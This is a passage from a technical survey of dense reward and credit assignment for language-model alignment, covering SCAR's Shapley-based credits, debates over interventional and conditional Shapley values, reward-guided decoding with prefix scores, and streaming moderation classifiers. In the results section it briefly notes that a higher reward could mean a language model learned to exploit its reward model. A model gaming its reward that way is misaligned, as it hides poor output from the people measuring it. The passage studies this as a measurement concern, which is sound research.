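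Cao and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They write that $v(S)$ could ideally be the expected finished score, which is the expected reward when the units in $S$ stay fixed and the current language model writes the rest. They describe the empty spaces as a practical approximation to it. They also list as a limitation the assumption that the reward model can "meaningfully score partial sequences", which they say may fail for a rule-based reward that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem. That failure would be easier to notice than a neural reward model's, because a neural reward model returns a believable number for any text.

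In the later *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025), Shuyuan Zhang, one of SCAR's authors, criticises earlier methods because they score partial texts that lie outside the reward model's training data, and presents SCAR as a solution. But SCAR also scores partial texts, including ones with gaps in the middle. If the reward model subtracted a fixed amount for every gap, this would affect all units equally, and their credits would not change because SCAR fixes the total. Errors that differ between units do change the credits. For instance, the sentence about carbon dioxide gets extra credit because removing it leaves "the gas" unexplained.

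*ShapE-GRPO* (2026) applies Shapley values to several candidate answers instead of the parts of one answer. Removing a candidate leaves the others whole, which avoids gaps within an answer.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with each extra unit and exceeds a million for a response with 20 units. SCAR therefore uses Owen values, a variant for players who belong to groups. It groups neighbouring units by grammar and considers only orders that keep each group together. The number of subsets to score then grows with the square of the number of units. Larger units also reduce computation. On one task, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens as units and 7 with phrases.

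Owen values can differ from Shapley values. Suppose an answer scores 1 if it contains at least two of sentences A, B and C, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value of each sentence is 1/3. If A and B form a group, the Owen values are 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and 0 for C. C gets 0 because it is only added when A and B are both present or both absent, and adding it doesn't change the score in either case.

### The score of the empty response

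SCAR's choice of zero for the empty response affects every credit. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to sentence A alone, −1 to sentence B alone and 2 to both together. With the empty response at 0, the two orders work out as follows:

- **A, then B:** A raises the score from 0 to 1, and B raises it from 1 to 2.
- **B, then A:** B lowers the score from 0 to −1, and A raises it from −1 to 2.

A contributes 1 and 3, for an average of 2. B contributes 1 and −1, for an average of 0. Other values for the empty response give other credits:

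| Score of the empty response | Credit for A | Credit for B | Sum of credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

B looks helpful in the top row, useless in the middle row and harmful in the bottom row, although the reward model's scores for A, B and the full response are the same in all three. A's credit is always 2 points higher than B's. In general, raising the empty response's score by $c$ lowers the credit of each of the $N$ units by $c/N$, so the units keep their ranking but the signs of their credits can change.

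The zero point of a reward model trained on preferences is arbitrary, so a score of 0 for the empty response doesn't mean "neither good nor bad". If every other score for this prompt were 2 points lower and the empty response stayed at 0, SCAR would give A and B credits of 1 and −1 instead of 2 and 0.

Researchers could avoid this by using the reward model's score for the empty response as $v(\emptyset)$. The arbitrary constant would then cancel in every credit. The credits would add up to the response's score minus the empty response's score, and this subtraction doesn't change which response to a prompt is best. However, an empty response is also unlike the training data, so its score may be unreliable.

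Cao and colleagues present negative credit as an advantage of SCAR, so the sign of a credit matters. In one example, a model continues a film review that begins "While some scenes were" by calling them "initially disturbing to sit through" but part of a "powerful and moving story". SCAR gives "moving" a credit of 4.0 and "powerful" 2.2, while most words in the phrase about disturbing scenes get negative credit. This ranking is sensible, and the signs have some meaning because the evaluator was a sentiment classifier. With a reward model trained on preferences, a negative credit would not show that a phrase made the response worse.

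### Results in training

Cao and colleagues tested SCAR on three tasks. On IMDB, the small language model GPT-2 continued film reviews and earned rewards for positive sentiment. On TL;DR, a one-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts. On HH, a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, a seven-billion-parameter model learned to give helpful answers. The last two tasks used reward models trained on human preferences.

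They compared SCAR with three other ways of delivering the same reward. Sparse reward delivers it all at the end, as in ordinary RLHF, and uniform reward gives every token an equal share. The third, attention-based credit, comes from Chan and colleagues and divides the reward using the reward model's attention weights. These are positive numbers that determine how much the network draws on each token when it computes the score. Chan and colleagues average the last layer's weights and give token $i$ the reward $\alpha_i\, r(x, y)$, where $\alpha_i$ is its share of the attention.

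Attention-based credit never alters the text, so the reward model scores only whole responses. But a large attention weight doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on the score. In the film review example, much of the credit went to the final full stop.

The table shows the average reward on test prompts after training, over five runs.

| Task | Sparse | Uniform | Attention | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
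| IMDB | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| TL;DR | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
| HH | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |

SCAR had the highest average on every task. Its lead over attention on IMDB is uncertain, because the attention results varied by 1.60 between runs. The other leads are large compared with the variation.

A higher reward could mean that the language model had learned to exploit the reward model, so Cao and colleagues also used LLM judges to compare finished responses. On TL;DR, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to those from sparse reward 61.2% of the time and to those from attention-based credit 60.3% of the time. On HH, GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's answers to those from the same two baselines 56.3% and 54.9% of the time, respectively. These results suggest that SCAR modestly improved the text itself, but they do not include a comparison with uniform reward.

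### Splits with the right total

Cao and colleagues prove that SCAR does not change the optimal policy, meaning the language model that would earn the highest average reward. The proof needs only one fact about the credits, which is that they add up to the original reward. If $c_1, \dots, c_N$ are the credits for a response, then for every policy $\pi$

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i = r(x, y) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

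Dividing the reward doesn't change the average total reward of any policy, so the best policy stays the same. RLHF usually also penalises the language model for drifting too far from its starting point, but this penalty doesn't change either.

The argument works equally well for an even split or a random one. It would also work if SCAR's partial scores were random numbers, because the Shapley values would still add up to the reward as long as the full response kept its real score and the empty response stayed at 0. The theorem therefore provides no evidence that partial scores are meaningful.

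Chan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for attention-based credit using potential-based reward shaping. This technique assigns each unfinished response a number, called its potential, and rewards the language model with the change in potential at each step. Over a whole response, these changes add up to the final potential minus the initial one, regardless of the potentials in between.

The theorem also gives little information about how training will go. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in these experiments, evaluates each token using the rewards that arrive from that token onwards. If a split put the whole reward on the first token, the total would be right and the theorem would hold, but PPO would have almost no information about which later tokens were good. On HH, uniform and attention-based rewards both ended up below sparse reward, although all three have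 the same optimal policy.

SCAR beat uniform reward by 1.54 on IMDB, 2.67 on TL;DR and 1.14 on HH. Since the split affects training, this is some evidence that its credits are useful. But unlike uniform credits, SCAR's vary in size, can be negative, and arrive at the ends of units. Any of these differences could affect how fast PPO learns, even if the partial scores contained no information about the units.

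A better control would be a random split with the same total, which Cao and colleagues do not report. The most direct way to make one is to shuffle SCAR's own credits among the units of each response, which keeps the total, the sizes and the timing the same. Training would work much worse with the shuffled credits if SCAR's credits helped PPO learn which units were good, and just as well if they didn't.

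Even that result would not show that the partial scores are accurate. The evaluator could have learned to associate the word "moving" with praise, so that the word raises the score in almost any context, just as fragments of questions triggered learned answers in the experiments by Feng and colleagues. The credits would then be useful for training, but the score of a response full of blanks might still be a poor grade or forecast. Testing $v(S)$ as a forecast would require comparing it with the scores of real completions.

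Chenchen Zhang's survey sets a similar standard for credit assignment in general. It describes measuring a unit's credit by returning to the point just before the unit, replacing it with an alternative from a stated distribution, having the same model finish both versions, and comparing their average rewards. Zhang argues that credit from a judge or a learned scoring model is only a proxy until researchers have checked it against real continuations or interventions.

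### True to the model or true to the data

SCAR's blanks are one answer to an older question about Shapley values, which is what a model should receive in place of a missing input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. Researchers have mostly debated it for models that read tables of data, with columns such as age and income. There are two main options:

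$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $x_S$ contains the kept inputs, and $\bar{S}$ marks the missing ones. The interventional version on the left fills in the missing inputs with values from the data, ignoring the kept inputs. If it keeps an age of five, it may fill in the occupation "surgeon". The conditional version on the right uses only values consistent with the kept inputs, so a five-year-old would have no occupation. The two versions agree when the inputs are independent, but the words of a response depend on each other.

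In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the interventional version with a simple example. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the first one unchanged. In the data, the inputs are always equal, and 0 and 1 are equally common. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1/2 above average. Interventional Shapley values attribute this whole difference to the first input. Conditional values give each input 1/4, because knowing that the second input is 1 reveals that the first is 1 too. But the model ignores the second input, so changing it would never change the output. Janzing and colleagues conclude that only the interventional version measures what causes a model's output.

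They also report numerical tests on linear models, but these add little because they treat the formula that interventional values produce for such models as the correct answer.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes the best case for the conditional version. They object that interventional values depend on how a model behaves on unrealistic combinations of inputs, which it was not trained to handle. They tested this on artificial data where they knew the right explanation. Each ordinary data point had 20 readings that were all near 0 or all near 1. In each outlier, the first five readings were near the opposite value from the rest. A model identified the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five readings the most credit. Interventional values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when the readings had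 little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. The interventional method had combined readings from different data points, which created new outliers, and the model's outputs for these affected the credits.

Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict people's incomes from census data, then fine-tuned it to stop depending on the column for sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the interventional credit for sex fell to zero. Conditional values were similar for the two networks. The zero is accurate as a measure of whether the network reads that column, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the predictions still reflected people's sex through related columns.

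Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so the explanation should be true to the model. On real loan data, they changed each applicant's most important features to average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they chose the features using interventional values. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success cares about the data, since many models could fit it equally well. Chen and colleagues simulated drug responses that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values identified more of the 40 because they spread credit across related genes when the model used only one.

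This resolution is convincing, and it applies to reward models. Scoring text with blanks is the right way to describe how a reward model reacts to blanks. But SCAR is meant to train a language model, which will hardly ever write a response full of blanks, so the reward model's reaction to them has little to do with the rewards the language model will receive. The expected score of the finished response suits this purpose better. It is a conditional value function in which the language model fills the gaps with plausible text.

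The objection from Frye and colleagues also applies to SCAR. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that a model can match the truth perfectly on realistic data and still get very different Shapley values if it behaves differently on unrealistic data. SCAR could therefore divide the reward differently for two reward models that give identical scores to every ordinary response.

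But Janzing and colleagues' objection also applies to the expected finished score. Suppose the bread response ended with "So that is how yeast makes the gas." If SCAR kept only this sentence, a language model filling the gap before it would probably write a good explanation of yeast. The closing sentence would then get credit for an explanation it did not cause. A prefix doesn't have this problem, because earlier words do influence what the language model writes next.

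*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a compromise in which fixing an input changes only the inputs it influences. The result matches interventional values when two inputs are related only through a common cause, and conditional values when they influence each other. In a response, earlier text influences later text, so a causal version of SCAR would let a sentence affect only the text after it.

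### Masks and positive shares

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses Shapley values to spread a reward over a response, but describes replacing missing tokens with a mask symbol instead of empty spaces. In its example, the text "I like apples" scores 2.1. The score is 0 when every word is masked, 0.3 when only "I" is visible, 0.5 for only "like" and 1.2 for only "apples". Together with the scores for pairs of words, these give Shapley values of 0.32 for "I", 0.62 for "like" and 1.17 for "apples".

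A mask is a single fixed replacement, like SCAR's blanks, and has the same basic weakness. It may be an even more unusual input than a blank for the reward models Koo and colleagues used, since these came from the Llama family and similar models, which are trained without masks. In practice, Koo and colleagues calculate Owen values, which they say provably equal Shapley values, but this is true only in special cases.

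The larger difference from SCAR is what happens next. Koo and colleagues apply the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and then multiply each share by the reward:

$$c_i = \frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j}}\; r(x, y)$$

For "I like apples", the shares are 21%, 29% and 50%, and the rewards are 0.45, 0.60 and 1.05. The total is still 2.1, so the theorem about optimal policies applies here too.

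Softmax depends only on the differences between credits, so the score of the empty response no longer matters. In the earlier example with sentences A and B, credits of 4 and 2, 2 and 0, or 1 and −1 all give A 88% of the reward and B 12%. But the zero point of the full response's score now matters more. If the full response scores 2, A gets 1.76 and B gets 0.24. If every score for the prompt were 4 points lower, the full response would score −2, and A would get −1.76 and B −0.24. The more helpful sentence would then receive the larger penalty.

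Koo and colleagues compared several ways of assigning credit on HH. They used a judge to measure how often each trained model beat the pre-RLHF model.

| Reward | Average score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 5.94 | 48.7% |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% |
| Shapley | 5.91 | 54.0% |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4% |

Shapley credit raised the win rate but not the average score. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, it raised the average score from 4.35 to 4.46 but lowered the win rate from 57.6% to 53.8%. Koo and colleagues also used an automatic search to combine different kinds of credit. A mixture of Shapley and LIME did best, with an average score of 6.58 on HH and a win rate of 64.8% on UltraFeedback. Adding attention made the results worse, which they attribute to running too few trials.

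In an example from UltraFeedback, almost all of Koo and colleagues' methods gave substantial credit to the end-of-response token. They suspect this is because the reward model learned to produce its score at that token. If so, masking the token disrupts the scoring itself, and the credit does not reflect the response's content.

The HH experiments of Koo and Cao used the same reward model, but Shapley credit raised the average score over sparse reward by 0.38 with SCAR, which uses blanks, and not at all with masks. The experiments also differed in how they converted Shapley values into rewards and in other training details, so the results don't show that blanks are better than masks. Comparing the two would require changing only the filler and checking the scores from each against those of responses in which a language model had filled the gaps.

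## Scoring unfinished responses while they are being generated

SCAR uses partial scores to train a language model. Reward-guided generation leaves the language model unchanged. A reward model scores the response after each new token, and its scores influence which token comes next. The scored text has no blanks or missing sentences, but it is nearly always unfinished. Developers use this method because retraining a large language model is expensive, while the reward model can be much smaller.

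### Choosing each token with a reward model

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) introduced a widely used version in *ARGS*, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search. It repeats four steps for every token:

1. The language model lists the $k$ most likely next tokens.
2. ARGS adds each of these to the text so far, which gives $k$ slightly different prefixes.
3. The reward model scores each prefix.
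4. ARGS multiplies each reward by a weight $w$, adds it to the token's log-probability, and keeps the token with the highest total.

The total for a candidate token $v$ is

$$s(v) = \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{1:i-1}) + w\, r(x, y_{1:i-1}v)$$

Another version of ARGS samples a token at random, favouring those with high totals.

Suppose the bread response has reached "It gives off". The language model gives "carbon" a probability of 50% and "gas" 30%. The reward model scores the prefix ending in "carbon" at 1.0 and the one ending in "gas" at 1.6. With a reward weight of 1.5, "carbon" gets −0.69 + 1.5 = 0.81 and "gas" gets −1.20 + 2.4 = 1.20, so ARGS picks "gas". The lower reward for "carbon" might be a mistake. "It gives off carbon" is false as a finished sentence, but the next token could have been "dioxide". ARGS needs a prediction of how good the finished response will be, and scoring only the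 text so far can make it choose the wrong token.

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS with a seven-billion-parameter model on HH, a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% compared with always choosing the most likely token. The percentage means little, because adding a constant to every reward would change it. The same reward model was also used both to choose the tokens and to measure the improvement. Better evidence comes from GPT-4, which rated the ARGS response as better than or equal to the ordinary one in 64.33% of cases.

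The average reward rose and then fell as Khanov and colleagues increased the weight $w$. They suggest that a high weight favours short-term rewards. Since the same reward model scored the prefixes and the finished responses, the fall also suggests that its prefix scores did not perfectly predict its final scores.

Researchers still use ARGS as a baseline. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), for example, runs it with 25 candidates per token.

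The arbitrary zero point of reward models does not affect ARGS. All the candidates for a token share the same prompt and earlier text, so any constant that depends only on these cancels. Only the differences between the candidates' scores have to be accurate.

### What training on complete responses leaves open

The usual training does not fix these differences either. Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses may give any score to a prefix. Their proof treats the score of a text as a sum of rewards for its tokens:

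$$r(x, y_{1:i}) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} r(y_j \mid x, y_{1:j-1})$$

The loss depends only on the totals for complete responses, and a total can be split among the tokens in many ways. If a three-token response scores 3, the token rewards could be 1, 1 and 1, which gives its one-token and two-token prefixes scores of 1 and 2. They could also be 10, −10 and 3, which gives the same prefixes scores of 10 and 0.

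Rashid and colleagues give the example of a reward model that scores every prefix zero and every complete response correctly. It has a perfect loss, but if ARGS used it, all candidates would get the same reward until the last token, so the language model would write almost the whole response as if there were no reward model. Worse, a reward model could give each prefix the negative of the score expected for the finished response without affecting the loss, and ARGS would then steer towards bad responses.

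The theorem shows that the loss doesn't guarantee good prefix scores, but trained networks may still produce them. A reward model uses the same weights for prefixes and complete responses, so if it has learned to reward clear explanations in finished answers, it will probably reward them in half-finished ones too. A network that scored every prefix zero would have to treat the end of a response completely differently from the rest, and nothing in training encourages this. Experiments have to show how good prefix scores are in practice.

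Rashid and colleagues' own experiments suggest that prefix scores contain some useful information. On TL;DR, a Reddit summarisation task, the average reward was −0.11 for ordinary sampling from the language model and 1.57 for ARGS. If the prefix scores had all been zero, ARGS would have done about as well as the language model alone. The comparison is imperfect because ARGS always took the highest-scoring token, while the baseline sampled at random.

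*From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested prefix scores more directly. It took pairs of responses from HH, cut both to the same number of tokens, and checked whether ordinary reward models scored the prefix of the preferred response higher. They did so 57% of the time after five tokens and 60% after 50. Guessing would give 50%, but even an ideal forecaster would be far from 100%, since five tokens reveal little about a response. Pairs that begin with the same five tokens also count as failures. Without knowing how well an ideal forecaster would do, we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the reward models.

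Rashid and colleagues compared a reward model's choices with those of two people on 40 pairs of summaries. They left a quarter of the pairs whole and cut the rest off at 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. The two people chose the summary in each pair that looked more promising. Excluding ties, the reward model agreed with them 80% of the time on the whole summaries, and 50%, 43% and 50% of the time on the cut ones. The lower agreement on cut summaries fits the concern the theorem raises, but with only about ten pairs at each length, the difference could easily be due to chance.

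Xie and colleagues found better agreement when they used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of human readers. Reward models agreed with these judges about which prefix was better more than 65% of the time at every length. The reward models' prefix scores therefore matched the judges' opinions of the prefixes better than they matched the result for the finished responses. In terms of the four readings, an ordinary reward model's prefix score seems closer to a grade than to a forecast.

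### Training on prefixes with inherited labels

Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS (Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling), trains the reward model on prefixes. The method cuts both responses in a training pair at the same point, labels the winning response's prefix as the winner, and applies the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

Each prefix gets the same label as the full response, so no one has to judge unfinished text. PARGS then scores tokens with the same formula as ARGS, but samples from them instead of always taking the one with the highest total.

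An inherited label can look wrong for an individual pair. A losing response may have started well and gone wrong later, so its opening counts as a loser even if it was better than the winner's. Over many pairs, however, the labels have a clear meaning. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward model,

$$\sigma\big(r(x, p_1) - r(x, p_2)\big) = P_{\text{data}}\big(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, p_1, p_2\big)$$

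where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the prefixes of responses $y_1$ and $y_2$. If one prefix scores 0.5 higher than another, there is a 62% chance that its full response wins. A PARGS score is therefore a forecast, but it forecasts the result of a comparison and not a finished score.

The forecast applies to the responses in the preference data. If the language model that PARGS steers is much better or worse at finishing an answer than the writers of those responses, the same prefix may have a different chance of winning.

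Flexibility alone is also not enough for the equation to hold, because the chances of winning may not fit any set of scores. Suppose that prefixes A, B and C each have three equally likely endings, and that the response with the higher finished score always wins:

| Prefix | Possible finished scores |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible combinations. To match these chances, A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. No network that gives each prefix a single number can do this, so PARGS scores can only approximate the chances in such cases.

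Rashid and colleagues compared the methods using a separate reward model trained on complete responses. The table shows the average reward over 100 prompts, with standard errors.

| Method | TL;DR | HH |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −0.11 ± 0.28 | −1.42 ± 0.21 |
| ARGS | 1.57 ± 0.21 | −0.97 ± 0.19 |
| PARGS, highest total | 2.06 ± 0.20 | −0.97 ± 0.18 |
| PARGS, sampled | 2.36 ± 0.20 | −0.88 ± 0.19 |
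| Best of 10 complete responses | 2.20 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.18 |

On TL;DR, PARGS beat ARGS by 0.79, a gap much larger than the error. Sampling accounts for some of the gap, but PARGS still led by 0.49 when both methods took the token with the highest total. GPT-4 also preferred the PARGS summary 73% of the time.

On HH, the gap of 0.09 is less than half the standard error of either average, and a significance test gave a p-value of 0.46. When both methods took the highest total, their averages were the same. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training on prefixes helped with dialogue. Generating ten complete responses and keeping the best did much better than any method that scored prefixes, though it requires ten responses instead of one.

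### Forecasting the average or the best ending

A forecast can also estimate the finished score itself. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a separate network, the prefix scorer, to estimate $V$, the expected finished score when the unsteered language model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ writes the rest of the response.

The simplest way to train the prefix scorer is to let the language model write complete responses, score each one with an ordinary reward model, and teach the network to predict the final score from every prefix. Training minimises the squared error, so when the same prefix can lead to different final scores, the best prediction is their average, which is $V$. Another method uses the fact that a prefix's value is the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by their probabilities. The network can then learn from existing responses,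 but it still needs the language model's next-token probabilities.

In both methods, the reward model scores only complete responses. Controlled decoding then samples each token with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,e^{\lambda V}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this is the best policy for an objective that rewards a higher $V$ at each token and penalises drifting from the language model. But $V$ forecasts the score of a response in which the unsteered model writes everything after the next token, while in practice the steering continues.

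*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FaRMA, which scores a prefix by the best completion it can lead to. FaRMA is also faster than ARGS because it scores all possible next tokens at once instead of running the reward model on every candidate. *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (Rashid, 2026) reports that FaRMA takes an average of 2.99 seconds per TL;DR summary, compared with 19.4 seconds for earlier methods.

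The choice of forecast can reverse the ranking of two prefixes. Suppose that every completion of a safe prefix scores 2, while a risky prefix leads to a score of 5 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the forecasts are as follows:

| What the prefix score estimates | Safe prefix | Risky prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Average finished score (controlled decoding) | 2 | 1.25 |
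| Chance of beating the other prefix's response (PARGS) | 67% | 33% |
| Best finished score (FaRMA) | 2 | 5 |

All of these numbers are correct, and which one to use depends on how the system continues from the prefix. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that the average is the best choice for a system that commits to one prefix and returns a single completion sampled from it. The highest finished score makes sense if later steering can reliably find the ending that scores 5.

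Reward-guided generation often aims to imitate RLHF without the training, and this goal requires a different forecast. Rashid and colleagues show that the exact next-token probabilities of an ideal RLHF model involve a sum over every possible continuation. Expressed as a prefix score, this sum is

$$V_\beta(x, y_{1:i}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\beta\, r(x,\, y_{1:i} z)}\big]$$

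where $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts against staying close to the original model. When $\beta$ is close to zero, $V_\beta$ is close to the average finished score, and when $\beta$ is very large, it approaches the best one. In the example, the safe prefix always gets 2, while the risky prefix gets 1.79 if $\beta$ is 0.2 and 3.63 if $\beta$ is 1. The correct ranking of two prefixes can therefore depend on the strength of the steering. The number of continuations grows exponentially with length, so computing the sum exactly is impractical. PARGS avoids the sum, but Rashid and colleagues prove that its token probabilities don't match those of any single RLHF model.

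A well-defined target also doesn't guarantee good scores. In experiments by Rashid and colleagues, controlled decoding scored 0.32 ± 0.33 on TL;DR, far below ARGS at 1.57, and −1.08 ± 0.21 on HH. Although Rashid and colleagues developed PARGS, a competing method, their results show that a network can learn the right quantity so poorly that it does worse than an ordinary reward model used on prefixes.

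### Agreeing with the full response and with readers

Xie and colleagues propose two conditions for a good prefix score. Score consistency requires prefixes to have the same order as the full responses:

$$r(x, y^1) \ge r(x, y^2) \;\Rightarrow\; r(x, y^1_{<t}) \ge r(x, y^2_{<t}) \quad \text{for every } t$$

Preference consistency requires the scores to match people's judgments of the prefixes themselves, whereas the first condition treats a score as a prediction about the finished response.

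Score consistency is a strange condition to impose on every possible response, as the safe and risky prefixes show. The risky prefix can lead to a response that scores 5, which is higher than the safe prefix's 2, so the risky prefix must score at least as high as the safe one. But it can also lead to a response that scores 0, so the safe prefix must score at least as high as the risky one. The two prefixes must therefore get the same score. Rashid and colleagues' reward model, which scores every prefix zero, satisfies the condition but provides no guidance.

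Xie and colleagues prove that a score-consistent reward model leads token-by-token search to the response with the highest score. Their proof assumes that no tokens tie for the top score.

Their method, SP-PRM, aims only to approximate both conditions. It cuts training pairs at random points and gives the prefixes the labels of the full responses, as in PARGS. A larger reward model trained on complete responses then scores each pair of prefixes. SP-PRM drops the pair if these reference scores contradict the label, and otherwise gives it more weight when the gap between the scores is larger. A gap close to 0 gets a weight of about 1.4, and a gap of 2 gets about 2.7. The reference model is supposed to represent human opinion, but it is also a full-response reward model scoring prefixes, which is the practice SP-PRM is meant to replace.

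After SP-PRM training, reward models scored the prefix of the preferred response higher about 65% of the time at 50 tokens, compared with 60% for ordinary reward models. The effect on generated text was also small for ARGS. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare steered responses on HH with unsteered ones, and counted how often the steered response won or tied.

| Reward model used by ARGS | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
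|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.33% | 52.67% |
| SP-PRM | 57.00% | 55.33% |
| Inherited labels only | 46.00% | 47.67% |

The method in the last row uses the same kind of loss as PARGS, but without the reference model, and it did worse than an ordinary reward model. Some of its responses were repetitive and incoherent, including a recipe with the instruction "Stir stir stir." The experiments used different models and different ways of choosing tokens, so they don't directly contradict Rashid and colleagues' results with PARGS, but they do show that training on prefixes can make steering worse.

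Prefix scores from ordinary reward models seem to hurt performance most in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a one-billion-parameter model solved 54% without steering, 45.5% with ARGS and 52.5% with SP-PRM. SP-PRM therefore recovered most of the loss but didn't improve on the unsteered model. A three-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, solving 61.5%, 55% and 61% respectively.

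### Measuring how much a prefix helps

Mathematics allows a more direct test of an unfinished solution, because a computer can check the final answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of an unfinished solution as the probability that it will lead to a correct answer. Researchers can estimate this probability by having a language model finish the solution many times.

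Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) argue in *From Correctness to Utility* that this probability mixes the value of the prefix with the difficulty of the problem. They propose measuring the gain instead, which is the change in the solve rate when a student model $s$ receives the prefix $p$:

$$g_s(x, p) = q_s(x, p) - q_s(x, \emptyset)$$

Here $q_s(x, p)$ is the probability that the student solves problem $x$ after reading the prefix, and $q_s(x, \emptyset)$ is the probability without it. Suppose a student solves an easy problem 90% of the time with or without a prefix, while another prefix raises its solve rate on a hard problem from 5% to 40%. The first prefix has the better forecast, but its gain is 0, compared with 0.35 for the second. Gain is a form of credit that comes from real completions, unlike the credits from SCAR.

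Zhou and colleagues measured gains with six small language models, which each wrote eight continuations per prefix. They then trained a reward model, the Prefix Utility Model (PUM), on 280,000 pairs of prefixes. The winner in each pair was the prefix with the higher average gain after adjusting for differences between the six models.

However, the pairs always came from the same problem. The solve rate without a prefix is then the same for both, and it cancels:

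$$g_s(x, p_1) - g_s(x, p_2) = q_s(x, p_1) - q_s(x, p_2)$$

PUM therefore learned essentially the same rankings as it would have from ordinary solve rates. Its scores also include an arbitrary constant for each problem, so a score of zero doesn't mean that a prefix is useless. Measuring gain separates how much a prefix helped from how likely the response is to succeed, but training on these pairs removes that separation.

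PUM still worked well in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

| Evaluator | 4 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model trained on step correctness | 43.2% | 23.0% |
| PQM, trained to estimate values | 42.8% | 53.0% |
| PUM | 57.4% | 73.6% |

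The process reward model became less accurate as the search grew, which suggests that a wider search found more prefixes that the model overrated. Likely explanations for PUM's advantage over PQM are that PUM learned from comparisons, combined the results of six students, and left out pairs the students disagreed on. Subtracting the solve rate without a prefix can't explain the advantage.

The value of a prefix also depends on which model continues it. Zhou and colleagues found that the students' results for individual prefixes agreed only moderately. Giving more weight to the weaker students produced a PUM that worked better for Llama-3.1-8B, while giving more weight to the stronger ones produced a PUM that worked better for the more capable Qwen2.5-32B. Their method also needs answers that a computer can check, so applying it to open-ended responses would require another way to judge success.

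### Stopping harmful responses early

Content moderation provides clearer evidence of how a network trained on complete responses handles partial ones. Some companies run classifiers while a chatbot is still writing so that they can stop harmful responses early, but these classifiers have usually been trained on complete responses.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *From Judgment to Interference*. They trained classifiers on complete responses, then ran them after every token and flagged a response once enough tokens had triggered a warning. They also trained a streaming content monitor for partial text. The table shows macro F1 scores out of 100. Missed harm and false alarms both lower the score, and harmful and harmless responses have equal weight as groups.

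| Base model | Complete text, standard training | Partial text, standard training | Partial text, streaming monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

Most of the extra errors were false alarms. The largest standard classifier flagged 7% of harmless responses when it read them whole and 37% when it read them token by token. Unfamiliar input may not be the only reason, since a classifier that checks a response after every token has many more chances to raise a false alarm than one that checks it once.

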